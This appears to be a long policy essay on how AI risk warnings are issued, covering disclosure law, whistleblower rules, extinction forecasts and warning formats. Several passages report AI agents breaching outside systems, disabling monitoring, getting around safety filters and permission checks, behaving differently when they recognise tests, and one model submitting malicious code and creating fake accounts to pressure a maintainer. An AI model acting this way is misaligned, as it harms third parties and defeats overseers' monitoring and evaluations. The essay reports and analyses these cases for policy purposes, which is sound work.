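According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that collects other outlets' reporting, OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had shown in July that it could do so, when it published preliminary findings about Hugging Face almost at once. The post also cites a Guardian report that Sam Altman did not mention the breach when he met Richard Marles, then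 acting prime minister, earlier in September.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologized for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese then called it constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

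OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the delay probably hurt nobody. It is still worrying that Services Australia did not notice the breach, because the public could then learn of it only when the developer chose to report it. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed its intruder and published the news within days. Any escape that a model hid from its victim would leave the public equally dependent on the developer.

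### The warnings of September and October

Most of the autumn's warnings, including the one Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic, came from people rather than incident reports. In early September, two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that the threat to humanity was getting too little attention. On September 12, Dario Amodei published his plan to slow the industry down.

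In his warning about extinction, Evan Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the newsletter *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). The two claims are compatible because a forecast for the next decade mostly concerns models that nobody has built yet.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says he called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

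The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described leaving and speaking up as the two ways to respond to an organization in decline. An AI researcher who leaves can speak more freely but no longer sees the evidence. Coxon and Robinson can describe what they saw before they resigned, but newer models will make much of it out of date within months. If many careful people followed Bengio's advice, the companies might find it harder to build dangerous models, but fewer people inside would be there to notice another alert like the one on June 27 and insist on stopping the test.

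Critics such as Chamath Palihapitiya suspect that the companies' warnings serve commercial ends, and a warning that a product might take over the internet does advertise how capable the product is. The warning could still be true, but a commercial motive affects how much listeners should infer from it.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's private evidence of danger has grown worse, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the company would issue a public warning nine times in ten if the evidence had grown worse, and six times in ten if it had not, because warnings are good for business. When the warning comes:

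odds = (1 ÷ 4) × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 0.375, or a probability of about 27%

A listener learns very little from a chief executive's essay warning of disaster, but an employee who gives up a well-paid job to make the same claim can be more persuasive. If a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the evidence has grown worse, and such a resignation is ten times as likely when it has, the resignation should raise that probability to about 71%. These numbers are invented, and an employee who had always expected disaster might resign whatever the evidence showed.

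Amodei's proposal is hard to judge this way. Slowing down alone would hurt Anthropic a great deal, but if every company slowed down together, the leading companies would stay ahead. His promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is better evidence of sincerity, because it would let them check his claims.

### Three lawsuits over what companies said

Three lawsuits filed between September and November are relevant to what a company can safely say. None had a reported ruling by early December, so their claims are still allegations.

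On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

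The subscribers face two obstacles. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors does not by itself show an agreement. In *Noerr* (1961), it held that competitors may campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Executives who ask the government to slow everyone down are therefore fairly safe from antitrust liability.

A private agreement between companies to hold back new models would be much riskier legally, even with good motives. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei's request for a waiver makes sense given that ruling. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until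 regulators provide it, companies could probably publish a joint assessment of the danger with little legal risk, as long as they did not also agree on a response.

The suit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits uses the warnings more directly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. They cite statements by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, and they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices.

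The nonprofits' argument is strong because a court can reasonably ask why a company is still building a product that its own executive believes might kill everyone. But a ruling that relied on such statements would give executives a reason to stop making them. The nonprofits may not get a ruling, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023, however, the state's highest court accepted that an organization could meet this requirement by spending resources to counter the practice it is challenging.

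California's suit against OpenAI is mainly about the company's safety promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that they were deceptive and that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls this conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from it. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since July.

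Bonta's complaint uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He has a precedent for focusing on what a company knew. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. An honest public warning weakens a claim that a company deceived people, but it also helps prove that the company knew of the danger.

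### What investors must hear

The law treats a warning in a share prospectus very differently. Buyers can sue over a false or missing material fact in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and magnitude, so an unlikely catastrophe can be important enough to require disclosure. The test resembles the P × L calculation for earthquake precautions.

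But the loss that matters here is the investors', and shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so for this purpose human extinction is no worse than an ordinary bankruptcy. The rules also don't require companies to estimate a risk's probability or say whether it has grown since last year. Leaving out a risk that later does harm can be very expensive, while including one that never materializes costs almost nothing. A careful lawyer therefore includes everything, which helps explain why Anthropic's prospectus lists so many threats to its business.

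For that reason, the "existential risks" passage is weak evidence that the danger has increased. But because of it, the company can no longer easily claim that it considered such risks fanciful.

Securities law is better at forcing companies to admit what has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility after such misuse had occurred. An AI developer whose models have already broken into other organizations would risk a similar lawsuit if it told investors only that such break-ins could happen.

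### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements to anyone, not just investors, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban does not cover statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

The second condition is the valuable one. If an executive sincerely reassured people without first asking the experts, as Bernardo De Bernardinis did in L'Aquila, they would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

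The ban in principle also covers exaggerated warnings, but a warning is much harder to prove false than a statement like "There is no danger." Amodei said that a swarm of agents "might" be able to take over the internet within a year, and a year without a takeover would not show that he was wrong to say so. The law therefore gives developers a reason to do as seismologists do and forecast how likely an event is instead of predicting whether it will happen.

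Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum for a large developer is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

### Protection for employees who speak

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform directors at least every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them without the report.

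The protection suits an employee who has seen a particular model escape. It works less well when the evidence is a series of small signs that together raise a tiny probability of disaster, because a company could argue that a 1% danger is not "substantial" and that a trend is not "specific." It helps that an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger meets the standard, but no one can be sure how a court would apply those words to a small chance of an enormous disaster.

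New York's general whistleblower law covers more people. It protects employees in any job, former employees and many independent contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It would extend similar protection to AI workers across the country, including contractors. It would cover reports of danger made to federal officials, to Congress or within the company, even if no existing law had been broken.

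None of these measures clearly protects an AI employee who goes straight to the public. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection for employees who go public after other channels have failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. A month earlier, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

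Other workers already have such a right. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was canceling marshals' flights during a hijacking alert. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who go public when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, including a risk of irreversible damage, or when officials fail to act in time. It applies only to breaches of certain EU laws, so a European employee would have to connect the danger to a breach of one of them, such as the AI Act.

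### Does the law punish warning more than reassurance?

As written, American law punishes reassurance more than warning. SB 53 and securities law both make it legally risky to understate a danger, and no American law makes it an offense to say in good faith that AI might cause a catastrophe. But two of the three autumn lawsuits treat leaders' warnings, or their support for slowing down, as evidence of wrongdoing. The third challenges reassurance but also uses the defendant's own disclosures.

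The earlier comparison of penalties shows how this could affect an executive. Suppose that the only penalty for a wrong reassurance is SB 53's maximum of $1 million, and that a warning that proves unfounded leads to a lawsuit costing $5 million to defend. Warning is then the cheaper choice only if:

P × 1 > (1 − P) × 5

P > 5 ÷ 6, or about 83%

Few executives will ever be that sure of a catastrophe. Real penalties for a wrong reassurance can be far higher, since victims and shareholders can also sue, and courts may reject such claims against companies that warned. But an executive can avoid both penalties by saying nothing, which is legal unless a specific duty to disclose applies. Under California evidence law, courts generally won't accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, but a company that warns of a danger before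 an accident gets no similar protection.

The threat of later punishment hardly works for the largest disasters. Courts could punish whoever had called a model safe if it helped attackers kill a hundred people, but no courts would be left if AI killed everyone. Any penalty for falsely reassuring people about extinction therefore has to come before the event. SB 53 allows this, because the attorney general can sue over a false statement before anyone is hurt.

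## What can a public AI warning say, and in what format?

California can penalize a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk, so a developer that wants to warn the public needs to know which claims it can support. It can usually show how often a model broke the rules in a particular test, but it has much less evidence for how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which is what the public most wants to know.

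### Can anyone test a probability of extinction?

Seismologists check their forecasts for reliability and skill, but nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way. Extinction would leave nobody to check them, and if people survive the next decade, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance and one who gave it 0.01% can both say that the more likely outcome occurred.

The most thorough attempt at such forecasts is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters," people with a strong record of forecasting other events, and they spent months trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

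| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', although both groups could see the same evidence and hear each other's arguments. Few participants changed their minds.

Evan Hubinger's estimate is higher still, at more than 10% within a decade. The tournament's medians, if spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, come to about 0.4% a decade for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Hubinger's figure is at least 25 times the experts' rate and 200 times the superforecasters'. The tournament's participants didn't claim that the risk was evenly spread. The tournament also took place before today's models existed, so part of the gap may reflect new evidence, though nobody can say how much.

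His estimate also changed as others repeated it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports that he made it in a post on X, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the words "more than." Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) dropped those words from the headline and added a condition in the summary, "without proper safeguards." That condition makes the forecast much less alarming because it implies that safeguards could lower the risk.

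Surveys of AI researchers have a larger sample but no better way to check the answers. In the 2023 round of the best-known survey, by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median rose to 10% when the question was about humans' failure to control AI causing that outcome. Such a failure is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first, and the wording must have influenced the answers.

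### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can defend a probability by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters of AI risk have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

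A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can also calculate how much dust would darken the sky. AI risk has no comparable theory because it depends on inventions and political decisions that no equation describes.

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgment and a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95%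 chance of ranking the first forecaster higher under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

They also see reasons for estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to work on it. Some scoring rules penalize a forecaster without limit for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. Officials may also misread the estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15%.

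The cost–loss calculation makes this unreliability more serious. At the $1 million per life that Gulia and colleagues used for L'Aquila, eight billion lives come to $8 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then justify spending $8 billion to remove it, while a 1% chance would justify $80 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. Nobody can tell governments which probability is closer to the truth.

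### What the critics' argument leaves room for

Their argument about scoring is weaker than it looks. It needs so many forecasts because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, a little over a thousand would be enough under the first scoring rule. An extreme exaggerator is even easier to catch. For someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the probability that none of them happens is:

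0.99^300 = 0.049, or about 5%

If none of the rare events a person forecasts happen, that person has probably been exaggerating their likelihood. But someone who estimates other rare events well may still have no skill at estimating extinction by AI, and the critics' point about the lack of past cases remains unanswered.

An official who avoids numbers and calls the risk negligible is still making a forecast, but in a form that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make such a forecast when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

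Numerical estimates can also be useful for events that have never happened before. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Anyone following the forecast could see the danger growing while newspapers disagreed. Wars are far more common than extinctions, so this example is a better argument for publishing changes in an estimate than for trusting any particular figure for AI.

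The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that they object mainly to using the numbers to justify policies that limit people's freedom, such as restrictions on releasing AI models. They reasonably expect a government to justify such policies to the people affected. A warning to back up files restricts nobody, so it needs less justification. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't want forecasters to stop publishing, only to explain their evidence and methods.

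A public warning could include estimates of the probability of extinction if it names the forecasters, shows the full range and labels the figures as judgment. The issuer should keep the estimates out of the headline and should not average them into one number, because that would hide an eightfold disagreement.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests of a model provide firmer evidence, but only if it behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Models increasingly recognize tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British government testing in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Researchers who only read what a model writes would miss most cases in which it recognizes a test.

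Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they are aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema, who writes on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results.

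Another LessWrong writer, peralice, tried to measure the effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The writer did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a tester who inadvertently revealed the task's purpose to Fable 5.2 could report about a fifth of the cheating that would otherwise occur.

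A model's misbehavior rate in a safety test is not necessarily a minimum for everyday use, because models can behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. OpenAI benefits from a finding that its models behave better with customers than in tests, so outsiders should repeat the comparison. For now, a warning should give a misbehavior rate as the rate in a named test, without converting it into a rate for everyday use.

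Testers can also be too quick to dismiss a model's bad behavior on the grounds that the model thought the situation wasn't real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

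### Incident counts and what they measure

A count of incidents avoids some of these problems because it concerns things that happened. But a count without a time period can't show whether the danger is growing. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 47,000. In a follow-up letter, the office of Texas congressman Greg Casar asked what period, models and types of test those runs covered. The rate would be three incidents a month if the runs covered one month, but one every eight months if they covered two years.

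Counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. AISI described its figures for cheating in tests as lower bounds because its monitoring tool may have missed some cases. A developer that searches its records carefully may report more incidents than a careless rival with more dangerous models.

Another problem with public databases is that they might grow when developers publish more risk reports, even if the developers' models behave better. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents and hazards, with a summary written by AI. The event it records is the publication of a risk report.

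An incident count is a measurement that others can check if it comes with the period, the number of runs and the search method. A statement that extinction is likely this decade, or that the risk is "low," is still a judgment, even if hundreds of pages of test results accompany it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based one such rating in February mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because its models already scored too high on most of the relevant tests for the results to be informative. The staff may well have been right, but the public needs to know that the rating was based mainly on their answers.

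Forecasts of smaller incidents could be useful and testable. An expert panel might estimate the chance that a developer will report a new break-in by its own agents in the next three months. After a few years, anyone could check the forecasts for reliability and skill. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar role for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. But the panel couldn't calculate the chance of a catastrophe from its results, because nobody has found a relation like Gutenberg–Richter between minor AI escapes and disasters.

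### What today's formats leave out

Four kinds of document now describe severe AI risks to the public, but none has all the parts of a good earthquake advisory.

| Format | Period | Baseline | Confidence | Requested action | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 extinction statement | None | None | None | Make the risk a global priority | None |
| Developer's risk rating | Usually none | The previous rating | In words | Rarely any for the public | Until the next report |
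| Government test report | Date of the test | Often other models | Sometimes a lower bound | Mostly for testers and developers | Usually none |
| Capability threshold | None | The level below | In words | Safeguards by the developer | Until the next assessment |

In a single-sentence statement on May 30, 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many others declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and a short statement might open up discussion. The statement did open up discussion, and people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it.

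The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI extinction risk compared how much attention AI and dangers such as nuclear war deserve, not how likely or how large those dangers are. The statement gave neither a probability nor a time frame, so it was not a forecast. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) still made it sound like one by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War."

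OpenAI's warning of September 2026 was more specific about the action but vague about the timing. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company didn't believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep developing at maximum speed "for much longer." A government that took this seriously would not know whether it had weeks or years to respond.

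Developers' risk ratings do at least show change, but readers have to follow them closely to see it. In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible." In April it rated the risk from a newer model as still very low, but higher than before. On June 25 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its document on Mythos 5, which had given the risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low." In August it did raise the rating to "low," according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Someone who had read only the uncorrected summary in June would have thought that nothing changed in August.

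A warning should also distinguish greater danger from greater uncertainty about the danger, and the August change combined the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanied the model's release in September, attributes the higher rating to "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But Mythos 5.1 behaved somewhat better than Mythos 5 in the automated audit. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the company found more danger or became less sure of its earlier estimate.

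AI developers define capability thresholds before they test a model, much as Japan sets its earthquake triggers in advance. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

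Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 takes judgment, whereas a seismometer can show within minutes whether an earthquake has reached magnitude 7. Companies therefore need a rule for unclear results. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. When a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range for a manipulation threshold, Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. Either response may be defensible, but a public warning system should decide in advance whether "we can't rule it out" counts as reaching the threshold.

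### A one-page warning

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long. Specialists need that detail, but a hospital manager needs a one-page version. The table below shows a possible format, filled in with Anthropic's September rating of the risk that Mythos 5.1 will act against its developers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. "Unknown" marks anything missing from the executive summary of the system card, since most readers won't read past it.

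| Field | What the issuer should state | Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What happened, when, how many times and in how many runs | The model sometimes got around safety filters or permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An outside tester saw it read files beyond its test environment. Number of responses monitored: unknown. |
| Test method | The claim tested, the method and its known weaknesses | Anthropic monitored internal use, ran automated audits and hired outside testers. Effect of test awareness on the results: unknown. |
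| Change from baseline | The same measure for an earlier period or model | Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low." In audits, the model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. |
| Probability or level | A probability with its event and period, or a level with its trigger | "Low." Probability, period and trigger for the next level: unknown. |
| Confidence | How sure the issuer is, and why | Lower than before, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. By how much: unknown. |
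| Dissent | Who disagrees, and what they think instead | Unknown. |
| Action | Who should do what | Unknown. |
| Expiry or review | A date | Unknown. Risk reports appear every three to six months, so the next was due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. |
| Corrections | Who checks the notice and can publish a correction | Anthropic corrected its own summary in June. Outside checker: unknown. |
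| Withheld details | What kind, for what reason, and who has seen them | Anthropic redacted the August report behind this rating. Reasons and reviewers: unknown. |

Specialists may find some of the missing answers in the longer documents, but the public should not have to search for them. Anthropic wrote the summary as a description of a new product, not as a warning, so its gaps are unsurprising. Still, they show how much work remains before people could use a rating like this to decide what to do.

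The observation field needs to include the number of responses because a small percentage can still mean many cases. If Anthropic had monitored 100 million responses, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 10,000 such responses. The company also reports that these actions were meant to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own, and a fair warning would include that.

OpenAI has published sensible advice for outside evaluators on how to describe their test methods. A report should identify the claim that the test was designed to check, such as that a model has a certain ability or that a safeguard works. It should also explain how the testers looked for problems that could distort the result, such as a model exploiting a shortcut to get a high score or refusing to attempt the task.

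The alert level matters most when nobody can defend a probability estimate. An issuer could decide in advance to publish an advisory whenever a developer's agents break into an outside organization, or whenever a model disables its own monitoring. Japan's fixed trigger let its agency issue an advisory in under three hours. The issuer of an AI advisory should state in it that meeting the trigger does not imply any particular chance of catastrophe. The issuer would also have to publish how thoroughly each developer had searched for incidents, since otherwise a company could avoid an advisory by searching less.

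The dissent field would have been useful at L'Aquila, where the experts said nothing when their chairman asked about a false theory. An empty box on a form shows that no one answered. If all the experts agree, they can write that, and each of them then shares responsibility for it.

An issuer could have filled in the action field for Mythos 5.1 without estimating the risk of extinction. The model had occasionally worked around permission checks, so organizations that gave it access to sensitive systems should have kept independent checks switched on, limited what it could reach and reviewed its records. These precautions are inexpensive and worth taking at almost any estimate of the extinction risk. Most households didn't need to do anything, and the issuer could have told them so.

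Someone needs to correct errors in public AI warnings. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as more serious than the change in rating, which got most of the press coverage. Anyone who judged the danger during those 11 months assuming that the filters covered every chat was mistaken. A corrected notice should go to everyone who received the original, with the changed figure at the top.

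### What to keep from attackers

Some details in a warning would help the people it is meant to guard against. A notice about a hacking technique should not include working attack code before the affected software is fixed, and a notice about biological weapons should never include the steps a model provided. The public rarely needs these details. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 without explaining how to make a weapon, and AISI described the attack on the software project in one sentence.

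A useful rule is to publish whatever helps people protect themselves and withhold whatever mainly helps someone repeat the attack. With software, some information does both, but only for a while. The software's maker can receive the full details at once, the public can learn which product to update, and researchers can publish the method after most users have installed the repair. The issuer could reconsider what it has withheld on the notice's review date. A dangerous biological method has no such repair, so its details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

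Officials and companies can also use secrecy to hide weak evidence or embarrassing facts, so someone independent has to see the complete version. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted text whose publication would directly increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. It showed all the redacted passages to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate.

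That is a good model for public warnings, except that commercial secrecy should not justify omitting anything that affects the warning's level, confidence or recommended action. If a company believes that revealing how it monitors its agents would help a rival, it can describe the weakness in general terms, but it should still have to disclose that the monitoring failed.

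## How should authority over AI warnings be divided?

Governments deciding who should warn the public about AI can copy only some of what works for earthquakes, because the two risks differ in several ways. One difference is that an AI developer creates the danger and owns most of the evidence about it. Seismologists have never needed rules about trade secrets, since nobody owns the San Andreas fault.

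### Where the comparison with earthquakes fails

Any university can install a seismometer, but outsiders can watch an AI company's internal agents only if the company agrees or a law requires it. The closest parallel in seismology is an earthquake caused by industry. In 2017, water injections at a geothermal project near Pohang, South Korea, set off a magnitude 5.5 earthquake. The injections had caused an earthquake above magnitude 3 seven months earlier, but the operators kept injecting. Seismologists' rule that people who assess a danger should have no stake in the answer applies even more strongly in such cases. But an independent AI panel would also need a legal right to the developer's records, which California's earthquake council has never had to ask for.

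An AI warning can change the danger it describes, unlike an earthquake forecast, which has no effect on the fault. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a serious break-in over the next month at 2% if a developer changes nothing, and at 0.5% if it cuts off its agents' internet access. If developers always cut off access, 200 such warnings will be followed by about one break-in instead of four. A critic looking only at the 2% figure would call the forecasts four times too high. Forecasters can still test their work as seismologists do, but they have to publish both figures and compare each result with the figure for what the developer did.

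A warning can also make things worse. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. News that one lab has reached a dangerous ability could likewise make other labs hurry. Fixed triggers like Japan's are still useful, but a company can time its tests to stay below a trigger, so outsiders have to check the measurements.

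*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans with a public authority, stating what they would do in each of a set of scenarios. The plans are meant to make rivals' reactions more predictable. Mengesha cites experiments in which people who understood the stakes still stopped cooperating to avoid a catastrophe when they were unsure where the danger began.

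Japan's agency could base its 0.4% on 1,437 past earthquakes. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and expert opinion is a poor replacement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least:

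1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85, or 85%

The risks overlap, so the combined chance could be much lower, but an issuer could not tell the public by how much.

Seismologists' practice of recording small events is still worth copying for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. An issuer can also publish an alert level without a probability. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends declaring phases of an incident, an approach borrowed from public health.

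Unlike earthquakes, advances in AI are something many governments want. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A few months earlier, Trump had called off an order asking companies to submit new models for government review, hours before he was due to sign it. He later signed one with a shorter review, as Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, recounted in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (2026). Officials in L'Aquila wanted calm for a few weeks, but a government that is counting on AI for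 growth has a lasting reason to reassure people. This makes it even more important that scientists settle the probability before officials discuss the effects of announcing it.

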